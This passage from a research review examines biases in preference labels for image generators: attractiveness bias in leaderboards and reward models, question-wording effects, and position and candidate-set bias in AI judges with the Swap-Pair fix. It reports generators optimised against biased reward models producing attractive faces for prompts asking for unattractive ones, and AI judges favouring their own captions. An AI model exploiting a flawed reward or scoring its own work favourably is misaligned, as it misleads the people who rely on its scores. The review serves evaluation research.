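| Average attractiveness | 34.1 and 67.9 | 63.5 and 53.7 |
| Lead when ranked by fidelity | AI by 117 | AI by 3 |
| Lead when ranked by aesthetic preference | AI by 131 | Photographs by 24 |
| Lead overall | AI by 124 | Photographs by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of votes, and a lead of 12 to about 52%. The gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in the first matchup but only 9.8 in the second, because participants found the generated faces more attractive overall. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) also found that people rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than real ones. A straight line through the two overall results would give the AI team a lead of about 19 points at equal attractiveness.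 This rough estimate suggests that attractiveness accounts for most of the 124-point lead, but not all of it.

The paper gives each rating a standard error of 0.6 points, but this reflects only the shuffling of the same votes. The uncertainty from having 47 voters is much larger. The researchers also chose the first matchup to have a wide gap in attractiveness, while votes on a real site cover many subjects besides faces. They present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of how much existing leaderboards are distorted.

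### The same preference in reward models

To test whether reward models show the same preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They edited the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA-HQ, which include "pale skin", "pointy nose" and "attractive". Four edits of each attribute in each portrait gave 16,000 images. The researchers ran the reward models on every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of the edits.

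They tested five reward models trained on human preferences. These included MPS, from the team behind the MHP dataset, and HPSv2.1, an update of HPS v2. The controls were CLIP and an aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets.

| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
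| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not among the top five |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not among the top five |

CLIP is an especially useful control because many of the reward models started as copies of it. CLIP doesn't show the pattern, so these models probably learned it from the preference labels.

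The editor may have changed more than the intended attribute, for example by making a face look younger as well as more attractive. The researchers therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs, focusing on HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, both on CelebA-HQ and on a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

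Other attributes could still explain this result, so the researchers also predicted the HPSv3 scores from the CelebA-HQ attributes together. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weaker predictors as its penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

The caption matters too. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each edited image, the correlations tended to fall, and ImageReward's disappeared.

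Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. This fits their finding that an instruction to judge fidelity weakens the effect, but the link is only a correlation that depends on a single reward model. ImageReward also differs from the other reward models in its prompts, annotators and underlying network. Its annotators scored the images before ranking them, which may have made them look more carefully.

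### Prompts for an unattractive face

A biased reward model matters more if it can make a generator produce images that don't match the prompt. The researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to adjust the starting noise for 20 steps, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate network they had trained on human ratings of photographs.

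Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α, an open generator, and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348. HPSv2.1 had access to the prompt but still gave higher scores to faces that contradicted the prompt. The attractiveness network matches CelebA's yes-or-no labels about 81% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a change as large as PixArt-α's.

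Another run with PixArt-α used three prompts, for an attractive face, an unattractive face and a face with no other description. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. According to an automatic classifier, 61 of the 300 faces changed from male to female and only three changed from female to male. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a smaller face generator with PickScore, by backpropagating through each reward model. Both models' faces became more attractive over three rounds.

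These experiments used one reward model at a time, without other constraints. Developers now usually combine several rewards, and a separate check on whether the image follows the prompt might prevent some of the damage. The concern is still relevant to current generators. Mannering and colleagues found that at least 10 of the 18 open-weight models on Arena's image leaderboard in August 2026 had undergone some form of preference tuning, but that count doesn't show how many of them favour attractive faces.

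### Removing attractiveness from the score

The paper also proposes a cheap correction. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(S − Ŝ)² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the old one. The mutual information I measures how much we can learn about a face's corrected score from its attractiveness, and is zero when the two are independent. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms.

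The correction deducts a fixed amount for each unit of attractiveness. Setting β₀ = −Cov(S, A) / Var(A) would remove the correlation, but the first term pulls β₀ towards zero, so some correlation usually remains.

The researchers generated 10,000 face images with each of five generators, fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each, and tested it on the other 9,000. Across the four most biased reward models, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

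This shows that the bias is easy to reduce in the scores, but the paper doesn't test whether the corrected scores still predict people's choices, or what a generator learns from them. The attractiveness network also inherits biases from the people who rated its training photographs. And because the researchers designed the correction for prompts that don't mention attractiveness, it doesn't solve the problem with requests for an unattractive face.

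### Wording and rating scales

Mannering and colleagues consider the effect of question wording their more durable result, because a later correction can't stop the bias from entering the data. They have little evidence for that effect, but earlier experiments also found that the form of the question changes the answers.

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues proposed a standard way to evaluate generators with human raters. Of the 37 papers they surveyed, only 20 used human raters. Just four of those gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

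A pilot with 200 images, half of them real photographs, compared general rating labels such as "poor" and "good" with descriptions of each point on the scale, such as "several minor discrepancies" from the text. With the descriptions, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for match to the text and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity.

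The improvement in fidelity may come partly from a change in the question. The first version asked about the image's quality, while the second asked whether it looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one. The second question is narrower and probably easier to agree on, but a dull, badly lit snapshot could get the top score. Higher agreement alone therefore doesn't show that one question is better for training a generator.

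How workers were screened mattered as much as how the questions were worded. With the second version of the questions, alpha for fidelity ranged from 0.11 among lightly screened workers to 0.53 among workers Amazon's labelling site had certified as its best. The lightly screened group also gave generated images much higher fidelity scores, averaging 3.81 out of 5 compared with 2.65.

Otani and colleagues recommended rating images one at a time, because comparisons need a shared set of baseline generators that soon becomes outdated. The main public leaderboards instead rank generators by pairwise votes. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest, though the researchers' criticism about missing details still applies to several of the preference datasets.

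Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of collecting human judgments on the same images in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*. Raters scored on a scale how well an image matched its prompt, judged the prompt word by word, answered questions about the image's contents, or chose between two images side by side. The team collected about 108,000 annotations on images that four generators made from 2,000 prompts.

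The format affected which generator looked worst. On prompts from existing datasets, Google's Imagen had the lowest average on the rating scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest on the separate questions. Raters generally agreed more in the word-by-word format and on the separate questions than in the side-by-side choices, for which alpha was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons between generators. When two images match a prompt about equally well, people will disagree about which is better even if they agree on what each one shows. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, which favoured comparisons.

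Ratings from each of the other three formats predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time, even on prompts that people judged fairly consistently. Some mismatches may be near-ties, but a reward model trained on ratings would still receive noticeably different labels for the same images than one trained on choices, even though all four formats were meant to measure the same quality.

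### One overall score or many detailed ones

If detailed questions produce more consistent answers, they might also produce better reward models. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested this with about 5,000 images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 on how well it would suit a purpose such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one overall score.

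One reward model predicted people's overall scores for images directly. Another first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, funny or photorealistic and whether it showed the right objects, then combined these predictions into an overall score. The direct model was better at predicting people's scores for new images. It would also be much cheaper if each extra label cost as much as an overall rating.

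This is weak evidence against asking people detailed questions, because the attribute labels came from AI models, mainly Google's multimodal model PaLI, rather than from people. If PaLI applies a label like "captivating" differently than people would, the detailed model starts with bad information. It also discards anything that the 12 attributes don't cover.

The direct model's advantage disappeared when people compared the images each model picked from a generator's output. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. They were often even less certain about individual qualities. For "funny", 98.6% of answers were "unsure".

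In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues replaced the human scores with artificial scores calculated from whether the AI labels described an image as photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a model trained on those three attributes did better than the direct model, while one trained only on other attributes did much worse. Detailed labels can therefore help, but only if the developer knows which qualities matter, which is usually what the developer is trying to learn from real human preferences.

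Annotators also took longer to answer some questions than others, averaging 52.7 seconds to give an overall preference, 56.1 seconds to compare distortion and 12.8 seconds to decide which image was funnier. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to choose a few questions carefully than to ask about every quality that might be relevant.

### Features, rules and harm

Some labels record whether an image breaks a rule, and these also depend on how the question is asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartments and a policy for online comments. Each rule banned three features. One group of workers was not shown the rule and reported which of the features each item had. The researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any of them. The other group read the rule and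 decided whether each item broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

More items counted as violations when people reported features than when people judged the rule directly. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the people who reported features what the judgements were for did not remove the difference. Models trained on the feature labels also labelled more items as violations than people who judged the rule directly.

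This study used ordinary photographs, but the result is relevant to generated images because the researchers asked different questions about the same photographs. It suggests that a developer who turns a content policy into a checklist of features may end up with a stricter filter than its annotators would want if they judged whole images.

For generated images, the closest study is *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 5,372 written comments on image safety. The comments appear to come from the same raters who produced the DIVE scores, so the study isn't independent evidence. The researchers conclude that guidelines influence which images people flag, but all the raters had the same instructions, so the study can't show what different guidelines would have done. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as encouraging neutrality, although the instructions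 in the appendix ask raters to draw on "your unique values and your personal experiences".

The comments are more useful for showing what raters considered without being asked. The instructions didn't mention image quality, but some raters treated a distorted face as disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign of pain. Others counted a mismatch with the prompt against the image, or judged the prompt as well as the image. It's unclear how common these habits are, because raters commented on only 16.8% of the images they saw and a third of the raters never commented. But the comments do suggest that a safety label can reflect image quality, so a model trained on such labels might learn to treat a badly drawn face as harmful.

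The study compares raters' answers to two questions, one about harm to themselves and one about harm to other people. About 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to other people than for harm to themselves. The increase was larger for men than for women (0.36 points versus 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 4), and larger for White raters than for Black raters (0.34 versus 0.14). The form didn't specify who the "other people" were, so raters may have had different groups in mind. If a developer asks only whether an image is harmful, each rater has to decide which of the two questions to answer.

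## Experiments on how AI judges choose between images

The wording of a question changes an AI judge's answers, as it does people's. The effect is easier to study in a model because researchers can repeat one question thousands of times and change a single detail. With open-weight models, they can also read the probability of each possible answer. If the judge has to reply "1" or "2", those probabilities show how strongly it favours one image.

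Developers question AI judges in three main ways. They can show the judge one image and ask for a rating, show two and ask which is better, or show all the candidates in one message and ask for the best.

### Ratings, pairs and lists

A judge that rates images sees only one at a time, with its prompt, so the other candidates can't affect the score, but the scores bunch together. According to *PosterReward*, a paper about judging posters, an open judge called UnifiedReward often gave several candidates identical scores, which made it useless for picking the best of eight. Chang and colleagues got finer ratings by averaging the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by their probabilities. Even so, when two images were less than half a point apart, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from Alibaba, matched the human order about 5 percentage points more often when it compared them directly.

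The order in which two images appear can also affect which one an AI judge chooses. MJ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for judges of generated images, includes pairs in which annotators have marked the better image. Chang and colleagues gave 729 of these pairs to five open-weight judges, and all five favoured the image that came first. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the annotators' preferred image 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% of the time when it came second. The gap was smallest for a version of UnifiedReward, which chose the preferred image 68.4% of the time when it came first and 61.0% when it came second.

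Combining the answers from both image orders raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.1%, and the best of the five judges reached 70.5%. After this correction, the judges still disagreed with the annotators on about 30% of pairs, so position explains only a small part of the disagreement.

A list lets the judge compare all the candidates in one message, however many there are, but more can go wrong with a list than with any other format.

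### Position bias in longer lists

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) had AI judges choose from three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts about life in ten countries. Human raters had already scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 48.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly across positions. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image in all three orders that Seo tried, so the human rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

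Across all the prompts, the images the AI judge chose had an average rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 expected from random choice and 0.799 for CLIP, which scores each image separately. Changing the labels from letters to arbitrary codes didn't remove the bias.

Qwen3-VL-8B did better in the same test. It picked the first image 27.3% of the time, and its choices beat CLIP's. But reordering the images still changed its choice on 43.0% of the prompts, and its position bias returns in other formats. Chang and colleagues found that the same model favours the first image in a pair but the last ones in a long list. With eight images, the last two positions produced 55% of the winners, compared with an expected 25%. The labels cause part of this bias. When the researchers reversed the numbering of three images without moving them, the last image's share of wins fell from 45% to 19%. A correction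 developed for one format may therefore not work in another.

Position bias is most harmful when the order is fixed. If a labelling script always lists one company's generator first, the labels will favour that company. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, as it does on voting sites.

Closed models have the problem too, although the evidence is thinner. *PosterReward* reports that when several posters looked alike and the first was good enough, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose the first one, then used most of its written reasoning to justify that choice. The paper gives no rate for this.

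For their own training data, the researchers had three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V) judge each pair of images in both orders. When they kept only the pairs where all six answers matched, 20,000 remained, and they classed 87.2% of these as correct. A looser filter that allowed one tie or error kept 70,000 pairs, with 78.6% correct.

Filters like this can also discard good labels. Seo kept only the prompts on which a judge made the same choice in every order. For the smaller Qwen model, the remaining choices were much better than random, and the removed ones were worse than random. For the larger model, the removed choices were also better than random, so the filter mostly discarded useful answers.

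### Candidate-set sensitivity

Chang and colleagues found another problem with lists, which they call candidate-set sensitivity. A judge's choice between two images can depend on a third image that it rates below both. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B confidently picked image A from a set of three. When the researchers added an image made for a different prompt, which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10 when shown alone, the judge switched to image B.

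This breaks a standard condition of rational choice, which the researchers take from the economist Amartya Sen. When a new option is added, either it or the old winner should win.

To measure how often this happens, they took 300 prompts from HPDv2's test set and the three images that people had ranked highest for each. They then added a fourth image, trying up to fifty different ones per prompt. They used only images that the judge rated at least a point below both of the two best images and that lost to each of them in a direct comparison, whichever image came first.

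Judges are also sensitive to trivial changes, so the researchers ran a control. They made fifty near-identical copies of one of the worse images, with slightly different compression, brightness and alignment, and added those one at a time instead. The table shows how often the winner depended on which of the fifty images was added.

| Judge | Fifty worse images | Fifty copies of one | Difference (points) |
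|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The added image itself almost never won. Its effect was to change which of the good images did.

These differences of 22 to 31 points come from fifty attempts per set, so they don't show how often a single bad image does harm. One worse image changed the original winner in 19% to 27% of sets, as did one of the near-identical copies. A plain grey square changed it in 15% to 22%, so almost anything added to the message can change a close decision. When the three original images were further apart in quality (first, fifth and ninth in the human ranking), Qwen3-VL-32B's difference shrank from 22.4 points to 8.8.

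Close decisions are normal in GRPO training, though, because all the images in a group come from one generator and one prompt. Chang and colleagues tested 128 groups of eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Reordering the images changed the judge's top pick in 62.5% of groups. In 89% of groups, at least one image's advantage changed sign, so training would have discouraged an image that it encouraged under the other order, or the reverse. Sending the judge an identical message again never changed the result.

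The researchers also replaced the eighth image with other poor ones. In 43.7% of groups, the choice among the other seven depended on which poor image they used, compared with 26.1% for near-identical copies.

Some of these changes would matter to a viewer. On a public benchmark where people rated images from 1 to 5, when reordering changed the pick, the ratings of the old and new picks differed by 0.48 points on average. By comparison, the best image for a prompt beat a random one by 0.62 points. Each image had only three ratings, so part of the 0.48-point difference is probably noise.

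The evidence on closed models is limited to one check with Claude Opus 5.5. Chang and colleagues gave it the added images that had worked best against Qwen3-VL-8B, three per set, and its answer changed in 15.8% of sets. But its answer also changed in 18.3% of sets when they asked the same question again, so the images had no detectable effect. They couldn't search for images that work against Claude itself, because their search needs answer probabilities and Claude returns only text.

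### Why averaging over orders doesn't fix it

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the list several times, moving every image through every position, and average the answers so that no image benefits from its place in the list. With eight images, reordering changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups without this averaging and in 25.0% with it.

Averaging did much less to reduce the effect of the added images. The difference in the table fell only from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, and for Qwen3-VL-32B it rose slightly, from 22.4 to 24.7. This is because averaging removes only the effect of the worse image's position, and the image's presence in every message still has an effect.

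Two other remedies left almost the whole effect in place. One corrected for the judge's preference for certain labels, and the other stopped the model from relating the images to one another while it encoded them. Replacing the other images with noise stopped the switches between good images, but then the worse image itself often won. Rating every image first and dropping the poor ones worked well until the researchers added images that passed the screen because their ratings were close to those of the best two.

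### How Swap-Pair works

Chang and colleagues' own solution, Swap-Pair, never shows the judge more than two images at once. It asks about every pair in both orders and adds up the log-odds:

m(A, B) = log-odds for A when A comes first + log-odds for A when B comes first

The log-odds for A are log(P(A) / P(B)), which is positive when the judge assigns a higher probability to A being the better image than to B. If m(A, B) is positive, A beats B.

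Suppose a judge prefers image A to image B by 0.4 in log-odds, but adds 1.0 for whichever image comes first. The log-odds for A are 1.4 when A comes first and −0.6 when B does. Asking only with B first would give a win for B, and counting one vote per order would give a tie. Adding the log-odds from both orders cancels the bonus for coming first and leaves 0.8, a win for A. Such ties are common. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image in both orders for 45% of the pairs of top-ranked HPDv2 images.

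Swap-Pair has to pick one winner from the pairwise results, which can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It uses a rule from tournament theory, in which one image "covers" another if it beats that image and everything that image beats. Swap-Pair removes all covered images, repeats this until no covered images remain, and then counts wins among the rest. It breaks ties by adding up the margins between the tied images.

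An example from the paper's supplement shows why the removal step matters. If A beats B by 0.5 in the cycle above and the other two margins are 3, each image has one win, so the sums of their margins decide the winner. The sums are −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. If an image D is added that loses to A and B but beats C, A and B have two wins each, and breaking the tie by their direct comparison would make A the winner. Swap-Pair removes D first because B covers it, meaning that B beats both D and C, the only image D beats. B therefore still wins.

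The researchers prove that adding a covered image can never change Swap-Pair's winner. In the fifty-image test, the difference fell to 1.4 points or less for all five judges. The proof guarantees stability but does not correct a judge's preferences. A judge that favors glossy skin will favor it in both orders, so Swap-Pair's results will consistently reflect that preference.

### Results in selection and training

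For the selection test, each method had to choose the best of several images, and the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice it achieved. They ran this test once with HPSv2.1 scores (eight images for each of 256 prompts) and once with human ratings (nine images for each of 800 prompts). For the training test, they used each method as the GRPO reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and counted how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained generator's image higher than the original's. Qwen3-VL-8B was the judge in both tests.

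| How the judge was asked | Messages per group of eight | Selection, by HPSv2.1 | Selection, by human ratings | Training, by HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% | 56.2% |
| List | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% | 55.0% |
| List, averaged over orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs, one vote per order | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% | 63.2% |
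| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% | 66.4% |

Swap-Pair comes first in every column, but its lead over counting one vote per order is uncertain for selection by human ratings and for training, where the 95% intervals for the difference include zero.

Removing covered images explains little of these gains. It matters only when no image beats all the others, which happened in 4.3% of the selection groups. The training reward is the share of other images that an image beats, so it doesn't use this step.

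The one-order reward shows how position bias affects training. The researchers always showed the earlier image in the group first, and the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image to 0.376 for the last. An image's place in the group is unrelated to its quality, so this difference in reward was noise.

HPSv2.1 is the main yardstick here, and it is itself a model trained on human labels. It was also the reward model whose scores rose most closely with facial attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' tests. When Chang and colleagues used it to select images on the benchmark with human ratings, it achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement, well below any of the methods in the table. (That benchmark's own automatic metric measures the match to the prompt, so its raters may have given less weight to looks.)

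The human comparisons of the trained generators therefore deserve more weight. Five raters judged images for 300 new prompts, giving 1,500 judgements per comparison. They preferred the generator trained with Swap-Pair over the original in 62.0% of judgements, over the one trained with lists in 58.6%, and over the one trained with one vote per order in 53.1%. The last result is compatible with no difference between the two generators.

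They also preferred it 58.1% of the time to a generator trained directly on HPSv2.1. That generator had an 83.6% win rate over the original by HPSv2.1's own scores. There were only five raters, but their preferences were in the same direction as the benchmark's human ratings.

The experiment also shows how much training runs vary by chance. Swap-Pair led lists by 11.4 points over 16 runs of each, but by only 1.1 over the first three runs. Results from a single run per method, such as Ban and colleagues' comparison of Arena votes with PickScore, could easily change if someone repeated the training. The better reward is also slower, with a training step taking 81 seconds with Swap-Pair and 44 with lists.

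### Favouritism towards particular models

A judge might also favour images from its own company's generator. This bias is hard to measure because those images may deserve their high scores.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to separate the two. Twelve multimodal models wrote captions for 4,500 photographs, and every model then scored every caption, both with and without human captions for reference, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The models were judging text about images, not generated images.

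The researchers arranged the average scores in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They first rescaled each column to the same average and spread to remove differences in how strict the judges are. They then did the same for each row to remove differences in how good the writers are. The remaining values show whether a judge scored a writer higher than the other judges did.

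All 12 models scored their own captions higher than the other models did. Without reference captions, this self-preference ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. In one case, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph.

These values are in standard deviations across the 12 judges, and the highest possible value is about 3.3. InternVL was therefore close to the largest outlier possible, but if the judges otherwise agreed closely, the gap in actual scores might still be small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reviews research on text judges, where the results are more mixed. In one comparison it describes, 20 judges assessed texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own writing while nine marked it down.

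One proposed explanation for favouritism in text is that models give higher scores to wording they would be likely to produce themselves. It isn't clear that this carries over to images, since the judge is often a different model from the company's image generator. The few available checks on images find little sign of it:

- *VIF-Bench* (2026), which covers images generated from several reference pictures, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges and got the same ranking of generators from both. The small differences in score run against favouritism. Gemini gave OpenAI's two generators about 0.1 points more than GPT-5 did, and gave Google's two generators 0.15 and 0.33 points less.
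- *MDMR-Bench* (2026), on a similar task, replaced a Gemini judge with GPT-5.4. The same three generators stayed on top, one from OpenAI and two from Google, while some of the lower places changed.
- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) tested weather effects added to images. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65% of the rain scenes made by Google's model, compared with an average of 86.7% across three judges. The paper suggests that this is self-criticism, but Gemini was about 20 points below the average on everything, so it seems to have treated Google's images like any others.

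A small bias can leave the ranking unchanged when the generators' scores are far apart, so these checks rule out only strong favouritism. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), in which AI agents make videos by writing code, reports some evidence of weaker favouritism. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored their own videos 0.16 and 0.20 points higher than the other judges did, while Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for its own. Because code is text, this result may be closer to the caption study than to image generation.

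### Judges that neglect the image

Newer benchmarks look for other faults. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models as judges of written answers to questions about images, again not of generated images. They recorded a score y from 1 to 10, then spoiled part of the input and recorded the new score ŷ. When the change should have made the answer unacceptable, they calculated

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

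and counted it as zero if the score rose. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5, and a fall all the way to 1 gives 1.

When a black rectangle replaced the image, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.19. With an unrelated image, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 0.96, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.30. GPT-5.1 was evidently scoring many answers on how plausible they sounded. These models are about a year old, and their successors may do better. A judge that ignored the images when comparing two pictures for the same prompt would have little to go on except their position.

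### Comparison with people

People have similar weaknesses. Arena found that its voters favoured the answer on the left in text comparisons. Chang and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto that showed decoy effects in consumer choice. The classic decoy is clearly worse than one option but not the other, and it draws people towards the option that beats it. The decoy images in Chang and colleagues' study were worse than both leading options, so the effect they found may have a different cause.

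The larger difference is that an AI judge can repeat one mistake throughout a dataset it labels, such as VisionPrefer, whereas a crowd's mistakes are more varied. Position bias is the easier kind of error to remove, because a developer can ask the model about every pair in both orders.

Combining several judges can help with the rest if they make different mistakes. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five models, which lowered the self-preference value to 0.15 while agreement with people stayed about the same as for GPT-4o alone. But Seo found that the images Qwen3-VL-4B and a weaker judge agreed on were worse than random ones when the weaker judge also favoured early positions, while those it agreed on with CLIP, which has no position bias, were clearly better than random.

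## Training experiments that replace human labels

Training a generator on an AI judge's labels can give much the same result as training it on human labels, even if the two sets disagree on many pairs, because training averages over thousands of labels. But if the judge's disagreements consistently favor the same kind of image, the generator will learn that bias. Researchers test which happens by changing the labels while keeping the generator and training method fixed.

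### VisionPrefer and its GPT-4V labels

An early large-scale attempt came from Microsoft Research Asia. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the VisionPrefer dataset with labels from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes in images. They collected 179,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, after filtering out unsafe ones and having GPT-4 rewrite some in plainer language. They generated four images for each prompt, choosing at random among four models that ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL.

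GPT-4V received the four images together and rated each from 1 to 5, with a short reason. It used separate requests to rate how well the images followed the prompt, their fidelity, their aesthetic appeal and their harmlessness. The image with the higher average across the four ratings won each comparison, and the team counts 1.2 million preference choices.

The labelling took about 15 days, according to the paper, with two accounts that could each send about 10,000 requests a day. That allows about 300,000 requests, but asking four questions about each of 179,000 prompts would take 716,000, so one of the figures must be wrong. Even the 36 or so days needed for 716,000 requests would be quick for a dataset of this size.

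As a check, the team had GPT-4V judge pairs that people had already labelled. It matched the human labels about 70% of the time, more often than Gemini Pro Vision or LLaVA 1.6. It also did better rating images than ranking them directly.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the GPT-4V labels. The table shows its pairwise accuracy on three sets of human choices.

| Reward model | Source of its labels | ImageRewardDB | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
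|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 66.3% |
| PickScore | App users | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| HPS v2 | Paid annotators | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| VP-Score | GPT-4V | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% | 70.5% |

The averages slightly favor the other three models, because each has one test set that comes from its own training data and VP-Score has none. On the two test sets that are new to both models, VP-Score beats PickScore by 3.4 points on one and trails by 0.4 on the other. In the same comparison with HPS v2, VP-Score is 0.6 points ahead on one and 0.3 behind on the other. A model trained on GPT-4V's labels therefore predicted people's choices about as well as models trained on other people's labels.

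VP-Score beats ImageReward on ImageReward's own test set. The two share the same network design, but ImageReward was trained on older images and on 137,000 comparisons, about a ninth as many as VP-Score. The result therefore can't show whether VP-Score's advantage comes from the judge that labeled its data or from the larger dataset and newer images.

### Human votes on the tuned generators

The more important test is what a generator learns from the labels. Wu and colleagues tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on VisionPrefer and on three human-labelled datasets with D3PO, a variant of DPO. Ten people then ranked the images. The table gives each tuned generator's win rate against the untuned model on prompts from three sources.

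| Training labels | DiffusionDB prompts | ImageRewardDB prompts | HPDv2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 54.3% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| HPD | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| VisionPrefer | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |

VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic are practically tied. They are never more than 1.2 points apart, and the margin of error is 4 to 6 points, based on the 270 to 510 or so judgements per figure that the win counts imply. When the team instead used ReFL with reward models, the results for VP-Score, PickScore and HPS v2 were within half a point of one another on every set of prompts. CLIP, which was not trained on preference labels, got between 52% and 54%.

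The procedure may have hidden real differences between the generators. Each generator made 64 images per prompt, a reward model picked the best three, and people ranked only those. With 64 images to choose from, a good reward model can find strong images even when the generator is mediocre. The test therefore measures the generator and the reward model together, and is weak evidence that the generators themselves had learned the same things.

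### The harmlessness question

One large difference between the generators was how often they produced images flagged as unsafe. The team generated 1,000 images from prompts meant to provoke unsafe content and ran a standard detector for sexual and other unsuitable content. The detector flagged 4.4% of the images after tuning with VP-Score, 21.1% with HPS v2 and 22.3% with PickScore.

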